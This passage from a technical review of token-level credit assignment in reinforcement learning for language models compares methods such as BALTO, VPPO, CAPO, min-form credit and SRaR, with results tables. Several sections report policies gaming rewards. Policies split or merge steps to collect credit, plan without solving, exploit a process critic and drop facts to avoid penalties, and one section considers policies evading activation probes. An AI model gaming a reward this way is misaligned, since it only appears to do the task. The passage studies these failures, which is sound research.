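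The second theorem concerns the chance $p$ that an answer is completely clean, with a reward of 1 for a clean answer and 0 for any other. GRPO's expected update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it shrinks toward zero as clean answers become rare, while BALTO's is proportional to $1-p$ and is largest when clean answers are rare. When nearly every answer is clean, GRPO's penalty for a faulty one, $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, grows without limit, but Li and colleagues argue that BALTO's advantages stay between −1 and 1.

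These extremes matter less in practice. With eight answers per group, GRPO can penalize a single faulty answer by at most about −2.6. The untrained policies wrote clean answers between 35 and 80 percent of the time, which puts $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ between 0.40 and 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. Individual questions can be much harder than the average, and BALTO should help most with those. BALTO's limit of 1 holds only when supported tokens outnumber wrong ones. With 30 wrong tokens and 3 supported ones, each supported token would get an advantage of 10.

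### Results with two model sizes

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks. ConFiQA supplies documents that contain deliberately false facts, and the model should answer from them anyway. RAGTruth covers several kinds of document-based writing, and FinLLM-Eval contains the financial questions from the first measurement.

*Faithfulness* is the share of answers without any unsupported claim. *Informativeness* is the share of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. *Q-Score* is their product. Each cell below gives faithfulness, informativeness and Q-Score in percent. The GRPO column shows the version whose reward is the share of supported claims, and FSPO is an adaptation that uses the same critic as BALTO.

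| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 / 100 / 68.2 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| 8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 / 100 / 40.4 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |
| 8B, FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 / 100 / 34.6 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 |
| 4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 / 100 / 80.3 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |
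| 4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 / 100 / 62.2 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 |
| 4B, FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 / 100 / 57.1 | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in every row and the highest Q-Score of any trained policy, but some of the margins are tiny. The FinLLM-Eval percentages are all consistent with a test set of 133 questions, so BALTO's 0.8-point faithfulness lead over GRPO on the 8B model would be a difference of one answer.

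The training critic, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also scored faithfulness. GRPO and FSPO trained with the same critic, so the comparison between methods is fair, but all of the trained models could have learned to avoid whatever this critic flags, not just unsupported facts. This may partly explain why the 8B model scored 98.4 percent on RAGTruth after training, while Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, scored 96.3 percent.

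Other measures don't depend on the critic. On ConFiQA, a program checks whether the answer matches the document. BALTO raised the 8B model's accuracy there from 70.6 to 80.2 percent, compared with 74.4 for the best GRPO version. The 4B model improved only from 36.8 to 38.6 percent. On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared BALTO's answers with answers from FSPO and two versions of GRPO. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the other method won less than half of the time, although a tie seems to count against it. In the remaining one, with the 4B model on FinLLM-Eval, GRPO won 57.7 percent of the time. None of these comparisons included the untrained model.

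### Facts lost along with the errors

BALTO training lowered the 4B model's Q-Score on two of the three benchmarks, from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. Faithfulness rose by more than 30 points on both, so the drop came entirely from lower informativeness.

Part of this loss comes from how the measure works. The untrained model scores 100 percent because its answers are compared with themselves. If it answered the same questions again with random sampling, the new answers would have at least as many claims as the old ones only a little more than half the time, unless ties were common. BALTO's 56.7 percent on RAGTruth could therefore mean that answers contain about as many claims as before. The measure also counts unsupported claims, so a policy that only deletes an invented fact from an answer scores 0 for that answer.

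The 42.1 percent on FinLLM-Eval is harder to dismiss, since more than half of the answers must contain fewer claims than the untrained model's. The effect is clearest with GRPO's cruder reward, which gives 1 for a clean answer and 0 for a faulty one. With that reward, the 4B model's informativeness was only 21.3 percent on RAGTruth and 23.3 percent on FinLLM-Eval. A model can easily avoid penalties by leaving facts out, and neither this reward nor BALTO's rule penalizes the omission.

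*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewards writing quality directly. Its critic marks unsupported spans, but the policy gets a single reward for the whole answer. An answer with marked spans gets a penalty equal to the share of its text that the critic marked. An answer with no marks gets 1 plus a score for qualities that include helpfulness and completeness. The quality score gives the policy a reason to keep a clean answer useful, but the single reward doesn't tell the policy where the marked spans are.

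### What happens when the marks change

Li and colleagues tested several changes to BALTO with the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval.

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 for supported tokens | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed reward of 1 for supported tokens | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
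| Half the balancing reward | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balancing reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| 20 percent of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20 percent of supported tokens falsely marked | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Penalties alone reduced informativeness, as expected, but also left more errors. The rewards for supported facts may keep the policy from replacing one error with another. Large fixed rewards, however, outweigh the penalties. With 30 supported tokens and 3 wrong ones, a fixed reward of 0.3 per token adds up to 9, compared with a total penalty of 3. Li and colleagues use these versions to represent RLFH's fixed rewards but leave out its value function, importance weights and informativeness reward, so the results don't show how RLFH itself would perform.

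Penalizing the whole false claim lowered the Q-Score by 15 points, even though the critic found the same claims. This is good evidence for marking the exact words, but wider marks also make the update stronger. If the 3 wrong tokens belong to claims totaling 12 tokens, the total penalty rises from 3 to 12, and the balancing reward for each supported token rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

The last two rows show the effect of the critic's errors. False marks on supported tokens lowered the Q-Score by 20.4 points, and missed errors lowered it by only 4.9. With 133 questions, the sampling error of each Q-Score is about 4 points, so the smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one is too big for that. However, the same percentage can produce many more false marks than missed errors. In the example, missing 20 percent of the wrong tokens leaves out less than one token on average, while falsely marking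 20 percent of the supported ones adds 6 penalties to the original 3, so two thirds of all penalties fall on correct words. False marks also affect clean answers, which BALTO would otherwise leave alone. The result is therefore a reason for caution about false marks at a given rate, but it doesn't show that one false mark does more harm than one missed error.

### How often the critic is right

To find out how often the real critic makes such mistakes, Li and colleagues had people check 90 answers, 30 from each benchmark.

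| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims false | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Finding the wrong words in false claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five claims the critic judged false were actually supported. The figures for finding the wrong words apply only to claims the critic correctly judged false. If the rates combine independently, about 77 percent of the marked words are wrong. That is far better than the translation critics' results, perhaps because this critic can look up each claim. But its remaining mistakes may be systematic, unlike the random ones in the test with added noise.

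Prompted critics did worse when Yu and colleagues compared them with the human labels in RAGTruth. Across nine general-purpose models, annotators had found errors in only 45 to 61 percent of the answers the models flagged. GPT-4o caught 93 percent of the faulty answers, but 44 percent of its flags were false alarms. These figures should look worse than figures for single claims, because one false mark makes a whole clean answer count as faulty. Still, they suggest that a check of 90 answers is too small to settle how reliable such a critic is.

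A critic can also be a small model trained to label tokens. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On flawed mathematical answers, the detectors' marks had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.69 against labels from GPT-5 and o3, with little difference between the smallest detector and the largest.

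### Probes on a model's activations

A *probe* is a critic that needs even less compute. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe scored an invented item higher than a supported one 87 percent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, produced the training labels. In a test with planted errors, it caught 80.6 percent of them and falsely flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items.

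*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in training. One pair of probes finds likely hallucinations in answers by Gemma 3 12B. The policy then decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and another pair of probes rates the retraction or correction. The reward is that rating multiplied by scores for readability and relevance. The marks therefore select the text to repair but don't penalize the original words. Unlike BALTO, this method can reward the right figure directly.

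The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which also made the rest of the answer more accurate. The trained policy on its own hallucinated only 10 percent less. It made almost as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer against 63.6, so this gain did not come from leaving facts out. As with BALTO, the same model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the training labels and graded the results.

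A policy might learn to produce activations that satisfy the probe without making its text more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and they found no sign that the policy had learned to evade them. The critic in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which measures the size of signals from a model's attention heads, also stays frozen during training. An accurate probe can still be a bad reward. For their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the same probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

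## Penalizing reasoning from its first wrong step

BALTO's critic can check each claim in a report separately, but the steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another. Suppose a school pays 40 dollars for 14 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils and sells the rest in bags of 5 for 2 dollars a bag. The policy has to work out the profit and writes:

1. 14 × 12 = 168 pencils
2. 168 − 18 = 150 pencils left
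3. 150 ÷ 5 = 35 bags
4. 35 × 2 = 70 dollars from sales
5. 70 − 40 = 30 dollars profit

Step 3 should give 30 bags instead of 35, so the correct profit is 20 dollars. Steps 4 and 5 follow correctly from 35 bags, but both results are wrong.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, covers only the earliest error because it is unclear whether the steps after it count as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labeling the solution up to each step instead of the individual step. If step 3 is the first wrong step, steps 1 and 2 together are sound, and any longer part of the solution is faulty because it contains step 3. This definition identifies the first wrong step but doesn't determine whether step 4 itself is correct.

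### What to do with the steps after the mistake

Training still has to put some weight on steps 4 and 5, even if that weight is zero. The simplest options are:

| Treatment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize everything from the first error | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignore everything after the first error | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge each step by its own logic | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

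Ignoring the later steps and judging them separately give the same weights here. The weights would differ if the policy made a second error at step 5 and wrote 70 − 40 = 20, because only separate judgment would penalize it. That error would also happen to produce the right answer, so a reward based on the answer alone would treat the whole solution as a success.

With an accurate value function, steps 4 and 5 would have advantages close to zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the policy reaches it 80 percent of the time from the end of step 2 but only 5 percent of the time from the end of step 3. Step 3 then has an advantage of −0.75, and step 4 can lower the expected reward by at most another 0.05. If step 4 instead corrected the 35, the chance of success would rise again and the step should get a large positive weight.

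Penalizing the later steps can still be reasonable, since it makes the policy less likely to build on a wrong number and leaves more probability for going back, but it also discourages correct arithmetic. *CausalOPD* (2026), a method for training a student model on repaired solutions, replaces the later steps. It keeps the verified steps fixed and trains only on the repaired step and what follows, which in this example would show the student the correct 30 bags.

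### Rewarding the steps before the error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), treats everything before that step as a *good prefix* worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88 percent began with at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34 percent of the steps on average. GRPO penalizes these correct steps along with the rest of the solution.

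To test whether good prefixes are useful, the researchers used the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The model failed eight of them in all 32 attempts but solved each at least once when it restarted from one of its own good prefixes. However, the comparison is uneven because each prefix got 32 new attempts, so a problem with 32 failed solutions could get up to 1,024 more. The model might have solved some of the eight from scratch with that many attempts.

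VPPO's reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the last token of a solution with the right answer} \\ \alpha & \text{at the last token of the rewarded prefix of a wrong solution} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Because returns are undiscounted, every token in a right solution gets 1, every token in the rewarded prefix gets 0.5, and the rest of a wrong solution gets 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's mean, counting each solution by the average over its tokens. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

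Suppose the five steps of the pencil solution are equally long and VPPO rewards steps 1 and 2. The solution's average is then 0.2. In a group of four, where every wrong solution has this pattern, the advantages are:

| Right solutions in the group | Right solutions | Steps 1–2 of wrong ones | Steps 3–5 of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

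GRPO would give no training signal for the group with no correct solutions. In the group with three correct solutions, even the good prefix gets a penalty, because most of the other solutions scored higher. A variant of VPPO prevents this by raising any negative advantage on the rewarded prefix to 0.

Liu and colleagues also prove that VPPO can need exponentially fewer samples in an idealized case, where the policy starts by guessing at random and the critic always locates the error correctly. If each of $H$ steps offers two choices and only one path leads to the right answer, answer-only rewards need at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while VPPO needs about $H$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20.

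The gains in practice were much smaller. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking mode | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

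The fairer comparison is with the version of GRPO that also skips the division, and VPPO beats it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Even this may overstate the lead, because Liu and colleagues chose the variant for each model by what worked best on these same benchmarks. They used the variant that protects the prefix for only the third model. With the opposite choice for each model, the lead would have been between 0.2 and 0.7 points.

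Results over many attempts are more encouraging. On two years of AIME problems, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 49.9 percent with GRPO to 53.4 percent with VPPO on the first model, from 53.3 to 59.9 on the second, and from 68.1 to 70.6 on the third. This fits the argument that protecting the start of a failed attempt preserves alternative approaches, while GRPO concentrates on the few that have already succeeded.

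VPPO also beat a method called RTS by 1.7 to 3.0 points. RTS gives a wrong solution more credit the later its first error comes, but spreads that credit over the whole solution. This poor placement could explain the result, but a weak signal could explain it equally well. With the settings that RTS's designers supplied, the printed formula gives a wrong solution at most 0.00005, which can matter only when every solution in the group is wrong and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences.

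### Splitting steps to earn the reward

VPPO prompts the policy to number its steps, and a program splits the solution at the markers "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole good prefix, the policy began to write many more steps. A long step that ends in a mistake earns nothing, but if the policy splits it into shorter steps, the ones before the mistake count as part of the good prefix. On one algebra problem, the policy trained this way took 26 steps to reach the right answer and used two of them just to repeat the same given equation.

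Liu and colleagues remedied this by withholding the reward from the last part of the good prefix, so that short steps just before the error earn nothing. They made this part as many tokens long as the question. The policy then solved the algebra problem in four steps, and the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4 to 35.4. Withholding the reward from a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9, and using a tenth of the solution's length gave 34.5. GRPO without the division scored 34.0, so the remedy accounts for 1.0 point of VPPO's 1.4-point advantage on this model.

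The formula suggests another reason why cutting as many tokens as the question contains works well. A wrong solution's total reward is $\alpha$ however long its rewarded prefix is, so the easiest way to get it is to begin with a step that can't be wrong. In the 26-step solution, step 1 only repeats the two functions given in the problem. This cut removes the reward from a solution that has done little more than restate the question. A longer run of safe steps could still earn the reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that VPPO still depends on the step format.

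Too large a reward for the prefix also lowers accuracy. Results were nearly the same with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but accuracy fell to 33.0, below GRPO, at 0.9, where a correct prefix gets almost as much reward as a correct answer.

### Listing every wrong step

VPPO ignores mistakes in solutions with the right answer and doesn't look for further mistakes after the first. *Credit Assignment Policy Optimization* (CAPO) addresses both gaps. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters a reference solution and have it list all the wrong steps in a single pass. They prompt this critic not to fault a step merely for using an earlier wrong result, so in the pencil problem it should list only step 3. But the critic has to list wrong steps only if it first judges the solution incorrect, so it may miss mistakes in a solution that reaches the right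 answer by luck.

The reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r - W_{\text{process}}\, \mathbb{1}(t \in \text{wrong step})$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With weights of 2 and 1, tokens in a right solution get +2, or +1 if they belong to a wrong step. In a wrong solution they get 0, or −1 in a wrong step. CAPO then subtracts the mean over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

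In a group with three copies of the pencil solution and one flawless solution, step 3 gets −1.33 and the other four steps get −0.35. If all four solutions are wrong in the same way, step 3 gets −2 and the other steps get +0.5. CAPO therefore singles out the error more sharply than VPPO does and treats steps 4 and 5 like any other correct step. But when the group contains a correct solution, the correct steps in a wrong solution usually still get some penalty.

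The balance between the process and outcome weights determines whether training puts more emphasis on the steps or the answer. If both weights are 2, a wrong step in a right solution earns 0, the same as a correct step in a wrong solution. With a process weight of 5, the wrong step earns −3, which is worse than any correct step in a wrong solution. Xie and colleagues tested four process weights on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the outcome weight fixed at 2. The average of the three mathematics scores was 29.3 for a process weight of 0.1, 30.2 for 1, 29.5 for 2 and 26.2 for 5. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores and don't match the ones printed in the paper. Only the largest weight clearly hurt performance. With that weight, the policy learned to write long, simple steps that were correct but didn't help it reach the answer.

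Because a single critique can be wrong, Xie and colleagues also collected four per solution and tried several ways to combine them. The strictest penalizes a step only if all four critiques list it, while the "majority" rule requires at least two. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller models and on four for the larger models.

| Policy | GRPO | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, all four agree | CAPO, at least two of four |
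|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

The stricter vote worked better for the two smaller models and the looser one for the two larger. Xie and colleagues suggest that small models need the most reliable marks, while larger ones benefit from more freedom to explore. The point about exploration is odd, because a looser vote penalizes more steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, penalizing every step listed in any of the four critiques gave the highest mathematics score, 35.0. That model may have gained more from catching extra errors than it lost from false marks.

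The GRPO baseline also looks weak. On both Qwen models, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning alone, which scored 29.9 and 31.3. The learning rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was only $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so GRPO may have barely changed the model. Half of CAPO's gain on this model came from AIME, where the rise from 3.6 to 10.8 percent is about two problems out of 30. The gains on two larger test sets, 3.5 and 3.8 points, are better evidence.

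As a control, the researchers gave GRPO a language model's verdict on each whole solution. This did about as well as GRPO alone, so adding a model's judgment isn't enough to explain CAPO's gain. But a list of wrong steps gives information beyond an answer check, and a verdict on the whole solution gives little. As with RELC and Text2Grad, a stricter control would subtract the same step penalties from the score for the whole solution.

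### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Many process reward models produce a graded score for each step, and the usual return adds these scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this addition is the main cause of reward hacking with such models. They propose *min-form* credit, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If step $w$ has the lowest of the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the return at step $t$ is

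$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

With made-up scores for the pencil solution, the two returns are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum-form return | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Min-form return | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, step 1 gets a large reward even though the answer is wrong, and each safe step added at the start raises the return further. Under min-form, extra safe steps add nothing. Steps after the worst one don't affect the return, so min-form doesn't penalize steps 4 and 5. But before a baseline is subtracted, it penalizes steps 1 and 2 as much as the error, just as scheme (b) penalized the words before "11.4". Cheng and colleagues accept this because the earlier steps led the policy to the worst one. VPPO instead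 assumes that those steps were worth keeping.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, only the lowest score keeps any weight. The ordinary undiscounted sum of the new scores then equals the min-form return, so the rest of the training code can stay the same.

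In one solution from their training, the first three steps discuss how to approach the problem and the other six carry out the calculation. Under the sum, the three planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps had negative returns, including the correct calculation before the first mistake. The policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

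With min-form, the same model scored 49.3 using only the critic's scores and 48.3 using only answer checks. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems to the critic's scores raised the result to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination reached 82.5 percent accuracy and the other two versions reached 60.0. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0 and the other two versions averaged 45.3 and 45.4. The evidence for combining the two signals is stronger on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where the combination beat answer checks alone by 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks.

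Min-form only delayed reward hacking. Without answer checks, the policy had learned to exploit the critic by step 270. Other remedies may make the sum usable. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the sum of future scores but normalizes it within each group and uses it only when every solution in the group is wrong, so the critic's scores can't conflict with the reward for a right answer.

### When a later step repairs the error

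Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back and correct it, which complicates any rule based on the first wrong step. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process reward models on solutions with right answers, some free of errors and others containing errors that were later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the critic that VPPO uses, accepted 98 percent of the error-free solutions and 88 percent of the self-corrected ones. Another critic, trained on labels from sampled continuations, accepted 79 percent of the error-free solutions and 27 percent of the self-corrected ones.

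Yang and colleagues therefore label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Under this rule, steps 4 and 5 of the pencil solution are wrong, whereas CAPO's prompt would leave them unmarked. A critic trained on such labels had an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the Qwen critic.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, put repairs into the critic's formula. For each step, their critic estimates the probability $b_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability $q_t$ that it repairs a faulty one. The probability that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

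$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,q_t$$

Suppose the pencil solution has a 95 percent chance of being valid after step 2, and the critic gives step 3 a 90 percent chance of breaking it and no chance of repairing it. The probability that the solution is valid falls to 9.5 percent. If step 4 then corrects the division, and the critic gives it a 90 percent chance of repairing the solution and a 2 percent chance of breaking it, the probability rises to about 91 percent. In reinforcement learning, this critic improved results by 2.1 percent on average over the Qwen critic. Its step labels came from human annotations collected by Lightman and colleagues. Those annotations stop at the first error, so the critic must have learned about repairs mainly from final answers.

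The training rules handle repairs differently even if the critic is perfect. CAPO can penalize the mistake without penalizing the correction. VPPO doesn't use its critic on solutions with correct answers, so a successful repair keeps its full reward. But if the policy repairs one mistake and then makes a fatal one, the rewarded prefix ends before the first mistake, and the repair gets the same weight as the fatal error. Min-form is the harshest, because a repaired error can remain the lowest score in a correct solution. Without answer checks, min-form therefore discourages solutions that recover from a mistake.

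### What each method needs from its critic

VPPO needs only the position of the first wrong step, which is easier to test than a set of scores. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, its critic marked the correct position in 63.2 percent of cases, an earlier step in 25.0 percent, and a later step in 7.3 percent. It found no error in 4.5 percent. Liu and colleagues consider only the late marks harmful, because these reward a wrong step. After an early mark, some correct steps lose their reward, but GRPO would have penalized them anyway. If the critic finds no error, VPPO gives no prefix reward.

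Late marks are the more harmful kind of mistake in VPPO, so the researchers chose the critic's threshold to reduce them. Treating a step as wrong when its score is below 0.8, instead of 0.5, cut late marks from 14.6 to 7.3 percent. The critic in *Cliff* (2026) also reports only the first mistake, but it is instructed to treat a step as correct when unsure. In VPPO, that instruction would tend to produce more late marks.

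CAPO's critic has a harder task because it must judge every step without letting earlier errors influence its verdict on later ones. Xie and colleagues use a critic much larger than the policy and give it the reference solution, though removing the reference lowered the mathematics average only from 33.1 to 32.4. A false error mark reduces the credit for only one step. Voting across critiques can remove it if the critiques make different mistakes, but not if they all misjudge the same kind of step.

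Min-form compares scores to decide which step sets the value, so scores must mean the same thing across steps and solutions. It is also the most sensitive to an occasional false low score. Suppose a critic independently gives each correct step a 5 percent chance of a very low score. A flawless ten-step solution has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such score, and the chance grows with the number of steps. Under min-form, that one score penalizes every step up to it. CAPO would reduce the credit for only that step, and VPPO would not have run the critic on a solution with the right answer.

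## Tracing rubric verdicts to the text they judge

A program can check a mathematical solution against a known answer, but an essay or a piece of medical advice has no such answer. For these tasks, researchers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A *judge*, usually a general-purpose language model, decides whether the output meets each criterion. The standard method, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), then combines the verdicts into one score:

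$$R = \frac{\sum_j s_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. GRPO uses this score to assign the same advantage to every token. The judge assesses each criterion separately, but GRPO trains the policy only on the total.

### One essay answer under four schemes

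Suppose the question is why Earth has seasons, and the policy writes three sentences of equal length:

1. Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees.
2. Summer comes when Earth is closest to the sun.
3. Europe and Australia have opposite seasons.

The rubric has three criteria of equal weight. The answer should mention the tilt, explain that summer comes to the hemisphere leaning towards the sun, and say that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. This answer fails the second criterion. Of the other three answers in its group, one meets the first two criteria, one meets the last two, and one meets none.

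The answer's score of 0.67 is above the group average of 0.5, so training on that single score makes the false sentence more likely. The table shows the weights on each sentence under RaR and three methods from 2026 that assign the verdicts to particular tokens. The methods use different scales, so the weights can be compared only within each row.

| Method | Sentence 1 (tilt) | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 (opposite seasons) |
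|---|---|---|---|
| RaR, one score | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| SRaR | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| CoCA | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Grad2Reward | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |

### A judge that names the step

In SRaR, the method in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, the policy numbers its steps, and for each rubric item the judge returns a verdict and the number of the step most closely associated with it. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for 16,560 mathematical problems by comparing correct and flawed solutions. The rubrics list steps that a standard solution needs, common mistakes, and unusually good ideas. These categories have fixed budgets of 0.8, −1.0 and 1.0 respectively, each split equally among the category's items.

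For a token in step $k$ of output $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage, based on whether the answer is right and, to a small extent, on its format. In the second term, $d_{k,i}$ is the total credit for the items tied to step $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that credit over the outputs that have at least one such item.

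If each sentence counts as a step, only the second term applies, because the essay has no accuracy signal. Each item is worth 0.27. Sentence 2 earns nothing, while the corresponding sentence earns 0.27 in two of the other answers, so sentence 2's normalized credit is −1. Failing the criterion carries no penalty in itself and lowers the sentence's credit only because other answers did better at that step. The comparison matches steps by number, so it can be misleading when step 2 of one solution corresponds to step 3 of another.

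Without the normalization, training collapsed. Items that every solution satisfied still brought credit, and the policy learned to put all its reasoning into one step, where every token received the credit for every item. VPPO's policy had done the opposite, splitting its steps to earn more reward.

The full method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 69.0 with RaR to 72.5 on Qwen3-8B, and from 73.1 to 75.8 on Qwen3-32B. Training the same models on answers alone with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, gave 67.3 and 72.3. On four coding benchmarks, SRaR beat RaR by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

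RaR and SRaR used the same rubrics, judge and training data, so better criteria can't explain SRaR's gain. But SRaR also rescales the rubric signal to the same strength as the accuracy signal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the reward is applied. Another version merges accuracy and rubric verdicts into one number, as RaR does, but applies that number only to the steps that received rubric scores, which comes closer to isolating that effect. With Qwen3-8B, this version scored 72.1, so most of the gain remains without separating the two signals.

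A policy that is wrongly credited with a rubric item still gets a positive weight on that step, so the paper's claim that the separation prevents the policy from gaming the rubric is too strong. Longer solutions also don't always benefit more, although the 8B model's results suggest they do. The 32B model gained 6.6 points over RaR on Minerva Math, where solutions average 1.6 steps, but only 0.8 on AIME 2025, where they average 3.6.

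### A signed budget for each criterion

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, start by splitting an output's advantage among the criteria. The budget for criterion $j$ in output $i$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{S}\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)$$

where $S$ is the sum of the positive weights and $\bar z_j$ is the share of outputs in the group that meet the criterion. The budgets add up to the ordinary advantage, without division by the standard deviation. In the example they are +0.17, −0.17 and +0.17. Such conflicts are common. In about half of the outputs during training, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to at least one of the budgets.

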